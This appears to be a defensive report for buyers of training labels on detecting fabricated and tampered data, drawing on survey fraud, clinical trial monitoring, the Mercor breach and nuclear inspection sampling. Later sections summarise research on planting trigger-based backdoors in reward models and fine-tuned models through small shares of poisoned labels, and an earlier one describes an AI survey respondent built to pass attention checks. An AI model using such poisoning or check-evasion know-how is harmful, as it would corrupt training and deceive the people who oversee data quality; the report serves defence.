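Re-interviews also offer little protection if the survey firm conducting them is inventing data. A dishonest firm can copy a real interview and change a few answers. Kuriakose and Robbins point out in *Don't Get Duped* (2015) that the copy looks realistic because the answers still fit together, and that it can escape several standard fraud tests. They proposed comparing every respondent's answers with every other respondent's and recording each person's highest match.

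Here is the calculation for three respondents who each answered eight questions on a five-point scale:

| Respondent | Answers | Match with A | Match with B | Match with C | Highest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 5 1 3 4 2 1 5 | | 87.5% | 25% | 87.5% |
| B | 2 5 1 3 4 2 3 5 | 87.5% | | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| C | 4 1 1 2 4 5 3 2 | 25% | 37.5% | | 37.5% |

Respondents A and B differ on only one question. Kuriakose and Robbins consider it suspicious when two respondents give the same answer to more than 85% of the questions, and they flag a survey if more than 5% of its respondents have such a match.

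Kuriakose and Robbins based the 85% limit partly on simulations of 1,000 people answering 100 yes-or-no questions at random. The highest match averaged 66% and never exceeded 85%. In two respected series of American surveys, fewer than 0.05% of respondents exceeded the limit. But when they tested more than 1,000 published surveys from around the world, they flagged nearly one in five.

Simmons and colleagues at the Pew Research Center replied that honest surveys can fail this test too, because real respondents often give the same answers. If two people have a 95% chance of agreeing on each of 100 questions, they will almost never agree on all 100, but they have a more than 99% chance of agreeing on at least 85.

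The reply repeated the simulation with questions on which opinion was often lopsided. In a typical simulated survey of 1,000 respondents and 60 questions, 15% of people gave the same answers as another respondent on more than 85% of the questions. With 20 questions, that share rose to 91%. Larger samples and questions with fewer options also produced more matches.

Pew's American telephone surveys, in which supervisors listened to live interviews, also failed the test for high matches. In four political surveys, between 12% and 39% of respondents had a high match. In a survey about religion, the figure was 39% among Mormons and 1% among Jews, because Mormons' answers were more alike. Deleting everyone with a high match would have removed a large share of the Mormons.

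Pew had an interest in the outcome because its international surveys were among those tested, according to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Can you trust international surveys* (2016). But the argument doesn't depend on trusting Pew, since anyone can repeat the simulations. Robbins answered in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016) that a flag is a reason to investigate, not proof of fraud, and that the limit doesn't suit every survey. The test had also helped the Arab Barometer, a survey project he directs, find a small group of fabricated interviews.

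So the test is useful for deciding where to look, but the "one in five" figure is not an estimate of how many surveys contain fraud. A better limit for flagging data would come from comparing it with similar work. Three firms carried out Pew's religion survey, and in samples of about 1,000 interviews from each, 4% to 7% of respondents had a high match. If one firm had reached 30% with the same questions and a similar mix of people, Pew would have had good reason to investigate it.

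### The "ant farm"

In April 2025, federal prosecutors announced charges against eight people over fabricated market research. Two American companies, Op4G and Slice, sold clients survey answers from panels of people who had signed up to take part. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Hampshire says in *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million* that senior leaders at Op4G decided in 2014 to raise revenue by making up answers.

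The fullest account is the *Plea Agreement* (2025) of Ryan Stoudt, a sales executive at both companies, in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire. The conspirators recruited employees, relatives and friends, whom they called "ants", to take the same surveys repeatedly while posing as different people. Each ant had an ID number and a spreadsheet tab of links, one for each fake respondent. The companies sometimes mixed the fake answers with genuine ones, a practice they called "scrambling the eggs".

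In a March 2020 email, Stoudt described a survey of adults with psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis who were on a biologic drug. It called for 10,000 responses and offered $6. Stoudt had tried it and thought it would take two or three minutes.

Clients did have safeguards, but the conspirators had an answer to each of them:

| Client's check | How the scheme got past it |
|---|---|
| Discard surveys completed too quickly | Tell ants how long to stay on the survey |
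| Discard repeated internet addresses | Tell ants to use a VPN |
| Ask questions that screen out the wrong people | Tell ants what to answer |

According to the plea agreement, Op4G and Slice billed clients more than $10 million for work that included ants' answers, and such work helped generate about 90% of their revenue over the last six years. Many deliveries mixed fake answers with real ones, so 90% is not the share of answers that were fake. Still, buyers can't rely on the 5% ceiling from studies of dishonest interviewers when a company's managers take part in the fraud.

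An insider ended the scheme, not the checks. Kristen Tripphahn joined Op4G as chief operating officer in February 2022 and discovered the fraud about six months later, according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers*. A buyer of labels could make insider reports more likely by giving the vendor's staff and annotators a way to contact the buyer directly.

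One client, the psychologist David Victorson, had been pleased with Op4G's work on an earlier survey and knew Stoudt personally. When Victorson asked the FBI about data he had bought in 2020, an agent told him there was no way to know how much was fake. He threw it all out and collected it again. The main findings held, though the numbers changed slightly. Other researchers retracted a published study of young adults with cancer.

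Victorson's result shows the risk of judging data only by the outcome. If fake answers don't change the conclusion much, a client who checks only whether the conclusion seems sensible will keep buying them. The same applies to a buyer of labels who checks only whether the model improved.

Frank Hayden, Daniel Harriman and Stoudt pleaded guilty in February and March 2026, and the court scheduled their sentencing for May and June (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, *Third Man Pleads Guilty*). A fourth defendant, Frank Nappo, pleaded guilty in August. Investigators allege that the fraud had at least 64 victims, including Google and Seattle Children's Hospital (WFEA, *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme*, 2026). The charges against the other four defendants were still allegations at that point.

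Contacting even a few randomly chosen respondents from each delivery would probably have exposed the scheme much sooner. But the panel company normally holds the contact details, so the client would need a contract that gives it access to them. Because an accomplice could answer the phone, the client should also ask for something harder to improvise, such as proof of the diagnosis.

### Which checks still work on online panels?

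Online panels resemble labeling platforms because people sign themselves up and earn more by working faster. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three ways of removing people who don't answer truthfully, using data from 11,114 Americans who took an online survey in November 2024.

- Trap questions asked about things that almost nobody has done. For example, 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that doesn't exist. Mercer removed the 18% who fell for at least one of four traps.
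- A commercial service called Sentry asked a few questions before the survey and examined each person's device and connection. It would have removed 48%.
- Voter file matching kept only people who gave a name and address that matched a national database of voters. It removed 64%.

Nobody knows which respondents were really bogus, so Mercer measured three symptoms of bad data before and after each screening:

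| Screening | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions | Gave a bad written answer | Extra support for options shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 12% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 1% | 7% | 3 points |
| Sentry | 2% | 5% | 4 points |
| Voter file | 12% | almost no change | 9 points |

Some of this improvement is built into the test. The traps were yes-or-no questions, so they removed people who say yes to everything, and Sentry also looks for yes-sayers and bad written answers. The last column is a fairer comparison, because neither method directly tests whether someone favors the first option. Trap questions did slightly better on that measure while removing far fewer people.

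Checking identities made the data worse. Half the respondents refused to give their name and address, and they were more careful than the rest. Only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who gave these details. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, possibly someone other than themselves. Labeling vendors have more reason to check identities, because they promise particular qualifications and people rent out accounts. But a vendor that adds intrusive checks should find out who leaves, since it may lose careful people who value their privacy and keep people who use someone else's identity.

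Cleaner data didn't always give a more accurate result, either. Before screening, the survey had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied in the 2024 election, which was close to the real result. Screening put Harris ahead by three to seven points. Mercer's explanation is that Harris's supporters were overrepresented among honest respondents, while bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, so the two errors had canceled out. If a buyer removes suspect labels and its model gets worse, the labels may still have been bad.

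Mercer also cites earlier research showing that two common checks, for people who finish too quickly and people who always pick the same option, miss most bogus respondents.

### Respondents that are AI

About 1% of written answers in Mercer's survey probably came from an AI. These were easy to spot because they contained phrases like "As an AI", and subtler ones may have gone undetected. The survey also took place in 2024, before tools that can operate a web browser by themselves became common.

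In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that kept up a consistent fictional identity and adjusted its reading time and typing to match. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Trap questions like Mercer's would be no harder for it, because a capable AI playing a retired teacher will deny having been to space.

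These checks can therefore still catch careless people, but passing them is no longer good evidence that a person answered. Westwood's test shows what such a system can do, but doesn't measure how many are being used in commercial panels. Companies that sell fraud detection have an interest in making the threat sound large. One of them reports in Quirk's, a market research magazine, that it routinely finds respondents using web proxies and software that imitates other devices. Device checks have an advantage over attention checks because a better chatbot doesn't automatically defeat them. However, they can't detect a respondent who uses an undisguised device and gets answers from a chatbot on a phone.

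### Checking trial data against patients' records

In a clinical trial, hospital staff record a patient's results in the medical file and then enter them in the trial's database. The traditional check is source data verification, in which a monitor travels to the hospital and compares the database with the file, often line by line.

Sheetz and colleagues (2014) examined 1,168 trials in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*. Staff changed 3.7% of the data after first entering it, and source data verification accounted for changes to 1.1% of the data. Common estimates put the cost of verifying everything at up to a quarter of a trial's budget. In a $20 million trial with a million recorded values, that would be up to $5 million for 11,000 corrections, or about $455 each, and many of the corrections would make no difference to the result.

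Source data verification is also better at finding typing mistakes than fraud. If a doctor invents a blood pressure reading and writes it in both the patient's medical record and the trial's data form, the two will match.

In 2013 the FDA encouraged drug companies to focus monitoring on the data and hospitals where errors would matter most, and to do more of it centrally. Central statistical monitoring compares hospitals with one another. For example, blood pressure readings might have a standard deviation of about 15 points at 19 hospitals but only 5 at the twentieth. With 30 patients, a gap that large is practically impossible by chance, and invented numbers often vary too little. A monitor who visits only the twentieth hospital might see nothing wrong. Other warning signs are too many readings ending in the same digit and appointments on days when the clinic was closed. Like a near-duplicate,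 an odd pattern needs investigation, since the hospital may just have a different machine.

These comparisons require individual patients' data. *False Individual Patient Data and Zombie Randomised Controlled Trials Submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2021) shows how much summaries can hide. John Carlisle, an anesthetist and an editor at *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal. For 153 of them, he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. He called a trial a "zombie" if it contained too much false data to be trustworthy.

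| What Carlisle could examine | Trials | Trials with false data | Zombie trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual patients' data | 153 | 44% | 26% |
| Summaries only | 373 | 2% | 1% |

Some of the spreadsheets contained blocks of numbers that repeated for different patients, a sign of invented data that an average would conceal. The gap between the two groups partly reflects selection, because the journal first requested spreadsheets where it had doubts. Carlisle also had to judge from the data alone, without visiting the hospitals. But selection is unlikely to explain all of the difference between 44% and 2%, so if a vendor of labels delivers only the majority's choice for each comparison, the buyer should ask for every annotator's choice, with an annotator code, the time, the order of the two answers and any later changes. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection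 for Machine Learning*, likewise recommend that labeling projects record time per item and revisions, as survey researchers do.

### How much can a set of choices reveal?

Even with complete records, invented data is harder to detect in a comparison than in a questionnaire or a patient's file. An invented blood pressure reading may be impossible or contradict the patient's age or medication, but someone comparing two answers could choose either one, and that choice rarely contradicts another.

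Duplicates are also harder to recognize. Suppose two people answer the same 20 questions, and a match on at least 18 looks suspicious:

| Type of answer | Chance of agreement per item | Chance of matching on at least 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among five options | 20% | about 1 in 31 billion |
| Random choice between two options | 50% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| Honest choice between two answers | 70% | about 1 in 28 |

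Real questionnaire answers aren't random either, as Pew showed, but a long questionnaire with many options still gives honest people much more room to differ than preference labels do. Collecting more labels only partly solves this problem. If 1,000 honest annotators all judged the same 100 comparisons, and each pair had an independent 70% chance of agreeing on each one, about 15% of them would match at least one other annotator on more than 85. Most annotators share far fewer than 100 items with any colleague. A buyer would do better to look for duplicates in the written justifications, because identical sentences about different prompts are hard to explain innocently.

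Checking for a preference for the first answer is more useful, because it needs no overlap between annotators. If the vendor shows each pair of answers in random order, careful annotators should choose the first about half the time. If 4% of labels come from people who always click on the first answer, its share rises to 52%. In a lot of 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is half a percentage point, so the buyer would notice the increase. Eckman and colleagues list a preference for the first option among the biases of AI models too, so this check may also reveal some copying from them. It won't detect annotators who choose at random. Mercer's screened respondents still favored early options by three or four points, so the buyer should compare vendors instead of expecting exactly 50%.

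Longer answers take longer to read, so a buyer can check whether an annotator's work times rise with answer length. This can catch people who avoid looking rushed. Op4G's ants knew how long to stay on a survey, and an annotator can just as easily leave a comparison open for four minutes. Somebody who always waits the same time will stand out, at least until they learn about the test and start matching their waits to the word count.

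## What would reveal deliberate tampering?

Unlike people who invent data to save effort, somebody who tampers may work hard at it. They can read every answer, pass every gold question and still falsify the few labels that matter to them. Tampering could come from three sources:

- An annotator can falsify their own labels, as the contractor who deliberately chose the worst answers did. With rented accounts, they can falsify many more.
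- A vendor's staff may be able to edit finished labels, or rewrite the instructions so that careful annotators produce the wrong ones. Managers could order this, but they would be risking the whole business, so a bribed or angry employee seems more likely.
- An intruder in the vendor's systems can do whatever the stolen passwords allow, which may include erasing the evidence.

Testing annotators does little to detect tampering by a dishonest employee or an intruder, who could change the annotators' labels before they reach the buyer.

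### The Mercor breach

In late March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models. The code collected passwords and keys from the computers that ran it. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed it had taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems from March 24 to 30 and downloaded data.

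After a breach, Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) attributes the alarm to the possible exposure of secrets about how AI companies select data and instruct annotators. Bindley (2026) reported in *USA* that a Meta spokesman confirmed the pause and an investigation.

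On June 25, Mercor (2026) announced that all frontier labs had increased their work with it over the previous few months. But 茄子 wrote in late July that Meta had not resumed work with Mercor, and Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta had ended the relationship. Perhaps Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

Nobody has publicly reported that the intruder altered any labels. But in its two statements, Mercor discusses only the exposure of information and doesn't mention whether it looked for changes. Stolen credentials can let someone edit files as well as copy them, depending on the permissions. Mercor says the effect on customers' information was "very limited" because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. To change labels there, an intruder would also have needed access to the customer's platform.

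To recheck the labels from the affected days, a buyer would need the right dates. The Next Web reports that the malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on March 27, but Mercor says the intruder got in on March 24. Even a breach that changes nothing can help someone tamper later if the stolen files include gold questions or show how the buyer decides what to check.

### How few falsified labels can change a model?

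The early work on this question came from Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They studied backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a particular signal, called a trigger. They falsified part of the harmlessness data in HH-RLHF, trained reward models on it, and measured how often the models scored the safer of two answers higher. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters:

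| Share of comparisons falsified | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 comparisons) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

An accuracy below 50% means the reward model usually scored the more harmful answer higher. A model with 13 billion parameters was just as vulnerable: its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 45.1% when 0.5% of the comparisons were false. Without the trigger, neither model got noticeably worse, so a buyer who tested them on ordinary comparisons would have found nothing wrong.

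Corrupting the finished model took far more false comparisons. The backdoor survived reinforcement learning only when about 5% of the comparisons were false, or 3% if the researchers trained for longer or attacked a single topic. Rando and Tramèr suggest that this training method tolerates tampering because it already has to tolerate so much disagreement between annotators. They thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker, but they also assumed nobody was checking for false labels.

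Newer research gives reasons for both more and less concern. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes PoisonBench, a set of tests in which the effect of poisoned preference data was log-linear. If that relationship holds throughout, raising the poisoned share from 0.1% to 1% does as much as raising it from 1% to 10%, so the first few false labels do the most damage. But *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis finding that an attacker may need to add many false comparisons to a dataset to mislead the training. Both findings could be right if a narrow change in behavior is much easier to cause than a general one.

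Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that clean data can make poisoned data more effective. They trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on examples to imitate, not on comparisons. In their main experiment, the target behavior was a harmless one, answering in German whenever the prompt contained a certain name.

After training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the larger model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples, it answered in German for 72% of the prompts that contained the name and for none of the others. The effect began at about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, or 0.5%.

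The proposed explanation is that poisoned examples alone don't show whether the unusual behavior goes with the name or with the kind of task. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task, which leaves the name. Clean data on unrelated tasks had no such effect in this experiment.

Clarke and colleagues also tested a harmful behavior on the 8-billion-parameter model. Before training, 4.3% of its answers to prompts with the trigger were misaligned. This rose to 6.7% when all the training data was poisoned, and to 15.7% when only 20% was poisoned. On ordinary prompts, the rate stayed close to its level before training.

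The paper also cites 2025 research in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data was in the training set. In other studies it reviews, clean data weakened the effect of the poisoned data. It isn't known whether the effect the paper itself reports occurs with comparison data or in much larger models. But data can pass a screening of its content and still change how a model behaves. A buyer who tests one vendor's delivery separately may also miss an effect that appears only after the data is mixed with other data.

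### Why a random sample struggles

Suppose 500 of 100,000 labels, or 0.5%, are false. By the zero-defect formula, a random sample of about 600 labels has a 95% chance of including at least one false label. Checking the sample at ten minutes per label would take an expert 100 hours.

But the expert also has to recognize the false label. If they recognize only one in 20 false labels, the buyer needs about 12,000 checks, which would take 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. The rate could easily be that low, because a tamperer can choose cases where either answer looks defensible.

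A buyer who correctly suspects tampering may still be unable to detect it. If an expert reviews a sample of 600 labels and disagrees with a fifth of the honest ones, the expert will flag about 120 honest labels and perhaps three false ones. Three labels are too few to form a pattern, and each looks like the 120 honest ones.

A buyer who knows which topic was targeted can check far fewer labels. If all 500 false labels are in one topic with 5,000 comparisons, a random sample of 29 comparisons from that topic has about a 95% chance of including one. But a buyer who has to cover 20 topics of that size needs 29 from each, or 580 in total, which is nearly as many as a random sample across all 20 topics would need.

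### What nuclear inspectors do

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also look for deliberate concealment. They check whether a country has secretly removed nuclear material from its declared stocks. Their starting point is the amount that would matter, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, and they choose a sample that would probably reveal the loss of that much. The usual approximation is

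n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

where N is the number of containers, d is the number that somebody would have to empty to get the critical amount, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. If a store has 100 containers of 2 kilograms each, d is 4. For a 5% chance of missing the theft, the inspectors have to check 53 containers.

A buyer of labels can use the same formula, but nobody knows the critical amount. In Rando and Tramèr's dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, it took 212 false ones to corrupt the reward model and about 2,100 to corrupt the finished model. A buyer would need to sample about 600 comparisons to detect the smaller amount, but only 60 to detect the larger. Both sample sizes assume that the inspector recognizes every false label.

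A thief might empty a few containers or take a little from every one. Inspectors therefore measure many containers quickly, to find empty ones, and a few precisely, to detect small losses. A buyer could similarly have one person skim many labels for obvious reversals and several experts study a small number of close calls.

The other useful idea is the inspection game, which mathematicians began to study in the early 1960s for arms control. In this game, the inspector can't check everything, and the opponent adapts to the inspector's plan. Suppose a buyer can audit only one of two lots, and an audit always finds tampering. Tampering would do $900,000 of damage in the safety lot and $300,000 in the coding lot.

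| Buyer's plan | Tamperer's best target | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| Always audit the safety lot | Coding | $300,000 |
| Flip a coin | Safety | $450,000 |
| Audit safety 75% of the time, at random | Either | $225,000 |

The 75% plan works even if the tamperer knows the percentage, as long as they can't predict which lot the buyer will audit. But it depends on audits that reliably find tampering. If an audit found tampering only half the time, the buyer would do best to audit the safety lot every time, because that lot would be the more tempting target even then. The buyer would still have to check a random selection of labels within it.

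Nuclear inspections also deter violations, because a government that is caught may face sanctions. A vendor caught tampering can lose its customers, but an anonymous intruder has little to fear. The buyer therefore needs defenses against intruders that limit the damage even when nobody recognizes a false label.

### Spreading the work

A buyer can start by limiting each person's share of the data. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that under standard training a single annotator can steer the resulting model by misreporting their preferences. If nobody may judge more than 50 of 100,000 comparisons, falsifying 500 takes at least ten accounts. Someone who rents accounts in bulk could get that many, so the limit has to apply to people rather than accounts, which brings back the problem of checking identities. The buyer also needs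 a limit for each topic, because 50 labels would be a quarter of a topic with only 200 comparisons.

Having several people judge each item is more effective. If one person controls 5% of the accounts and the vendor randomly assigns three accounts to every item, that person has a majority on only 0.7% of items. In a workforce the size of HelpSteer3's, they would need 320 accounts to control the outcome of roughly 290 of the 40,476 comparisons, and they couldn't choose which ones.

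Having different people write the prompts and judge the answers may also help. In HH-RLHF one person did both, which would give a dishonest annotator more control over the data. Rando and Tramèr mention separating the roles as a possible improvement but didn't test it.

None of this stops a vendor's employee from editing the finished file. To detect such edits, the buyer can send the same items to separate vendors and compare their labels, although a small random overlap won't reveal much. Suppose honest vendors agree on 70% of items, and the 500 false labels are reversed, so that those labels match the second vendor's only 30% of the time. If the buyer sends a random 5,000 of the 100,000 items to both vendors, it should expect about 1,500 disagreements even without tampering. The overlap will contain about 25 false labels, which add about ten disagreements, while chance alone moves the total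 by about 30.

If the buyer instead has all 5,000 comparisons on the targeted topic labeled a second time, the false labels add about 200 disagreements, which would stand out clearly. This costs the same, but the buyer has to guess the topic and know how often honest vendors disagree on it. It makes sense to start with the topics where tampering would do the most harm.

Separate vendors can share freelancers, and they can also run the same software, as the thousands of companies affected through LiteLLM did. There don't appear to be any published tests of overlap between vendors, or of limits per person, against real attempts to tamper.

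### Protecting the record

A digital signature is a cryptographic fingerprint that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An annotator's device could sign each label along with the item, the time and the annotator's code, and send a copy straight to the buyer. If a vendor's employee or an intruder later edited the label, the signature wouldn't match. If the buyer discovered that somebody had been tampering, it could find and remove all of that person's labels, then retrain.

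Like a fingerprint, a signature doesn't prove that the label was honest. An intruder who steals the key can also sign anything. In the LiteLLM attack, according to The Next Web, the hackers used a real maintainer's credentials to release malicious versions of the library, so the release came from an authorized account. Signing keys should therefore stay off the vendor's servers.

The buyer should also keep these records out of the training text. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing anything that identifies the source of an example, such as a distinctive template, because it could act as a trigger. They haven't tested this. Digital signatures are well established in software, but there is little public evidence that anyone uses them for labels.

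Access controls are simpler. The buyer can have annotators work on its own platform, let vendor staff read labels but not edit them, and require a second person to approve any correction. These controls give a vendor's employee or an intruder fewer chances to change labels, but they don't stop an annotator from deliberately entering false ones. The buyer's own staff could also still tamper with the data. Mercor says that independent security researchers now test its defenses continually. Such tests can show whether an outsider could break in, but not whether anyone has already changed a label.

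### Testing the model and limiting the harm

A buyer can also look for tampering in the finished model. Rando and Tramèr's results show that ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal it, and a buyer can't try every possible trigger, but may not need the exact one. When Clarke and colleagues used a prompt that only resembled the trigger, 9.5% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. A buyer could take a model trained on the full mixture of data and test it with many varied prompts on sensitive subjects. If it behaves oddly, the buyer could repeat the training, leaving out each vendor's labels in turn, to see whether the behavior disappears. With five vendors, this takes five more training runs, and the method would miss any behavior that the testers didn't think to look for.

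Another approach traces which comparisons most influenced a reward model's scores. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tried this on HH-RLHF. Of 100 comparisons that the method flagged, people judged 47 to be mislabeled. Random checking would find far fewer if errors were rare, but these labels came from an existing dataset, and nobody had shown that the errors were deliberate. The method also depends on the examples the buyer uses to measure influence. If none contains the trigger, labels that matter only when it is present may appear harmless.

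Buyers can also train a model in ways that keep a limited number of false labels from doing much harm, even if nobody finds them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) drops some comparisons or gives them less weight, and proves limits on how far up to K reversed labels can skew training. The buyer has to choose K without knowing how many labels are false, and dropping comparisons introduces its own error because some of them will be honest. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) calculates guarantees against an attacker who adapts during data collection. Its experiment with feedback data used a simple reward model that adds up weighted features of each answer, so developers of large language models can't yet rely on the same guarantee.
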